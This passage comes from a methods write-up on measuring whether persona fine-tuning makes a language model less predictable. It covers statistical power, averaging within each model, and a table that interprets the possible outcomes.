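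Suppose ten runs of each kind give average skills of 40 for the sham, 41 for the impersonal style, 33 for gentle Clara and 35 for brisk Clara. The two Claras together average six points below the sham, with a standard error of about 1.5, which is good evidence that a pronounced character makes this model harder to predict. Gentle Clara averages two points below brisk Clara, with a standard error of 1.8, so the experiment doesn't show whether the choice of character matters.

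For the prompts and the steering, the researcher should calculate the change within each model and then average these changes over the runs. If one model is unusually hard to predict under every prompt, that extra difficulty cancels out, so the standard error may be much smaller. Rewordings of one question shouldn't count as separate questions. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* kept all versions of a question together when estimating uncertainty.

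Ten runs of each kind may be too expensive for a large model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trained once per setting, except that it repeated one setting five times with different samples of the training documents. The spread across those repeats gives a rough idea of σ, though the study describes it as a lower bound because the samples came from the same pool. Enough runs on a smaller model would probably support a firmer conclusion, but only about that model.

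### Reading the results

The table lists some patterns the experiment could produce. "Less predictable" means a lower skill score on questions that the descriptions don't answer directly.

| Result | What it would support | Best remaining alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Both Claras are less predictable than the sham, and the impersonal style is not | A pronounced character makes the model less predictable | Persona training changed the model more than the sham training did |
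| Only gentle Clara is less predictable | Gentleness matters, and having a strong persona in general does not | Her advice is vaguer, so judges classify it less reliably |
| All four fine-tunes, including the sham, are less predictable than the original model | Fine-tuning itself makes the model less predictable | Forecasters were already familiar with the original model |
| Both Claras are more predictable, but only with the right description | Knowing the character helps forecasters in new situations | The descriptions hint at the answers in ways the reviewers missed |
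| Both Claras have better Brier scores but no more skill | The personas make the answers more uniform | The test had too few questions on which their answers varied |
| The Claras' answers vary more between repeated runs, but forecasters estimate their probabilities just as well | The personas add randomness without making the character harder to understand | Longer answers give random sampling more chances to change the result |
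| Clara's paragraph makes the sham less predictable, but training as Clara does not | The effect depends on how the persona is produced | The trained persona was weaker than the prompted one |
| Resetting gentle Clara's warmth restores the sham's predictability, and the unrelated change does not | Much of the effect passes through the warmth direction | The reset also offset a change that training made elsewhere |
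| No clear difference, with a margin of nine points | Very little | A real effect that three runs of each kind were too few to detect |
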